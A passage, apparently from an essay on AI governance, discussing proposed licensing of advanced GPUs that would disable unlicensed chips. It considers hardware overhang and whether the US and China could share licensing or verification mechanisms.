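According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. He had earlier described a similar plan to Reuters, in which unlicensed chips would not start at all.

Licences that disabled chips when they expired would make smuggled chips useless, not just easier to find, if the mechanism worked. They would also give a government something close to what Berglas wanted, without anyone having to collect the computers. The government could shut down large-scale AI by not renewing the licences, and could reverse the decision later. But the chips would still exist, so the danger of hardware overhang would remain, because a country that learned to bypass the licences could use all of its chips at once.

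A worldwide limit would raise the question of who issues the licences. Neither China nor the United States would let the other decide when its data centres may run. If both had to approve every licence, either could stop the other's AI industry by withholding approval. Recording mechanisms like Shavit's are easier to share, since they let each country see whether the other is cheating without letting it shut down the other's data centres. Even these mechanisms would have to be in Huawei's chips as well as NVIDIA's. American law can require them only in chips that depend on American technology or companies, and export controls have given China good reason to build chips that depend on neither.
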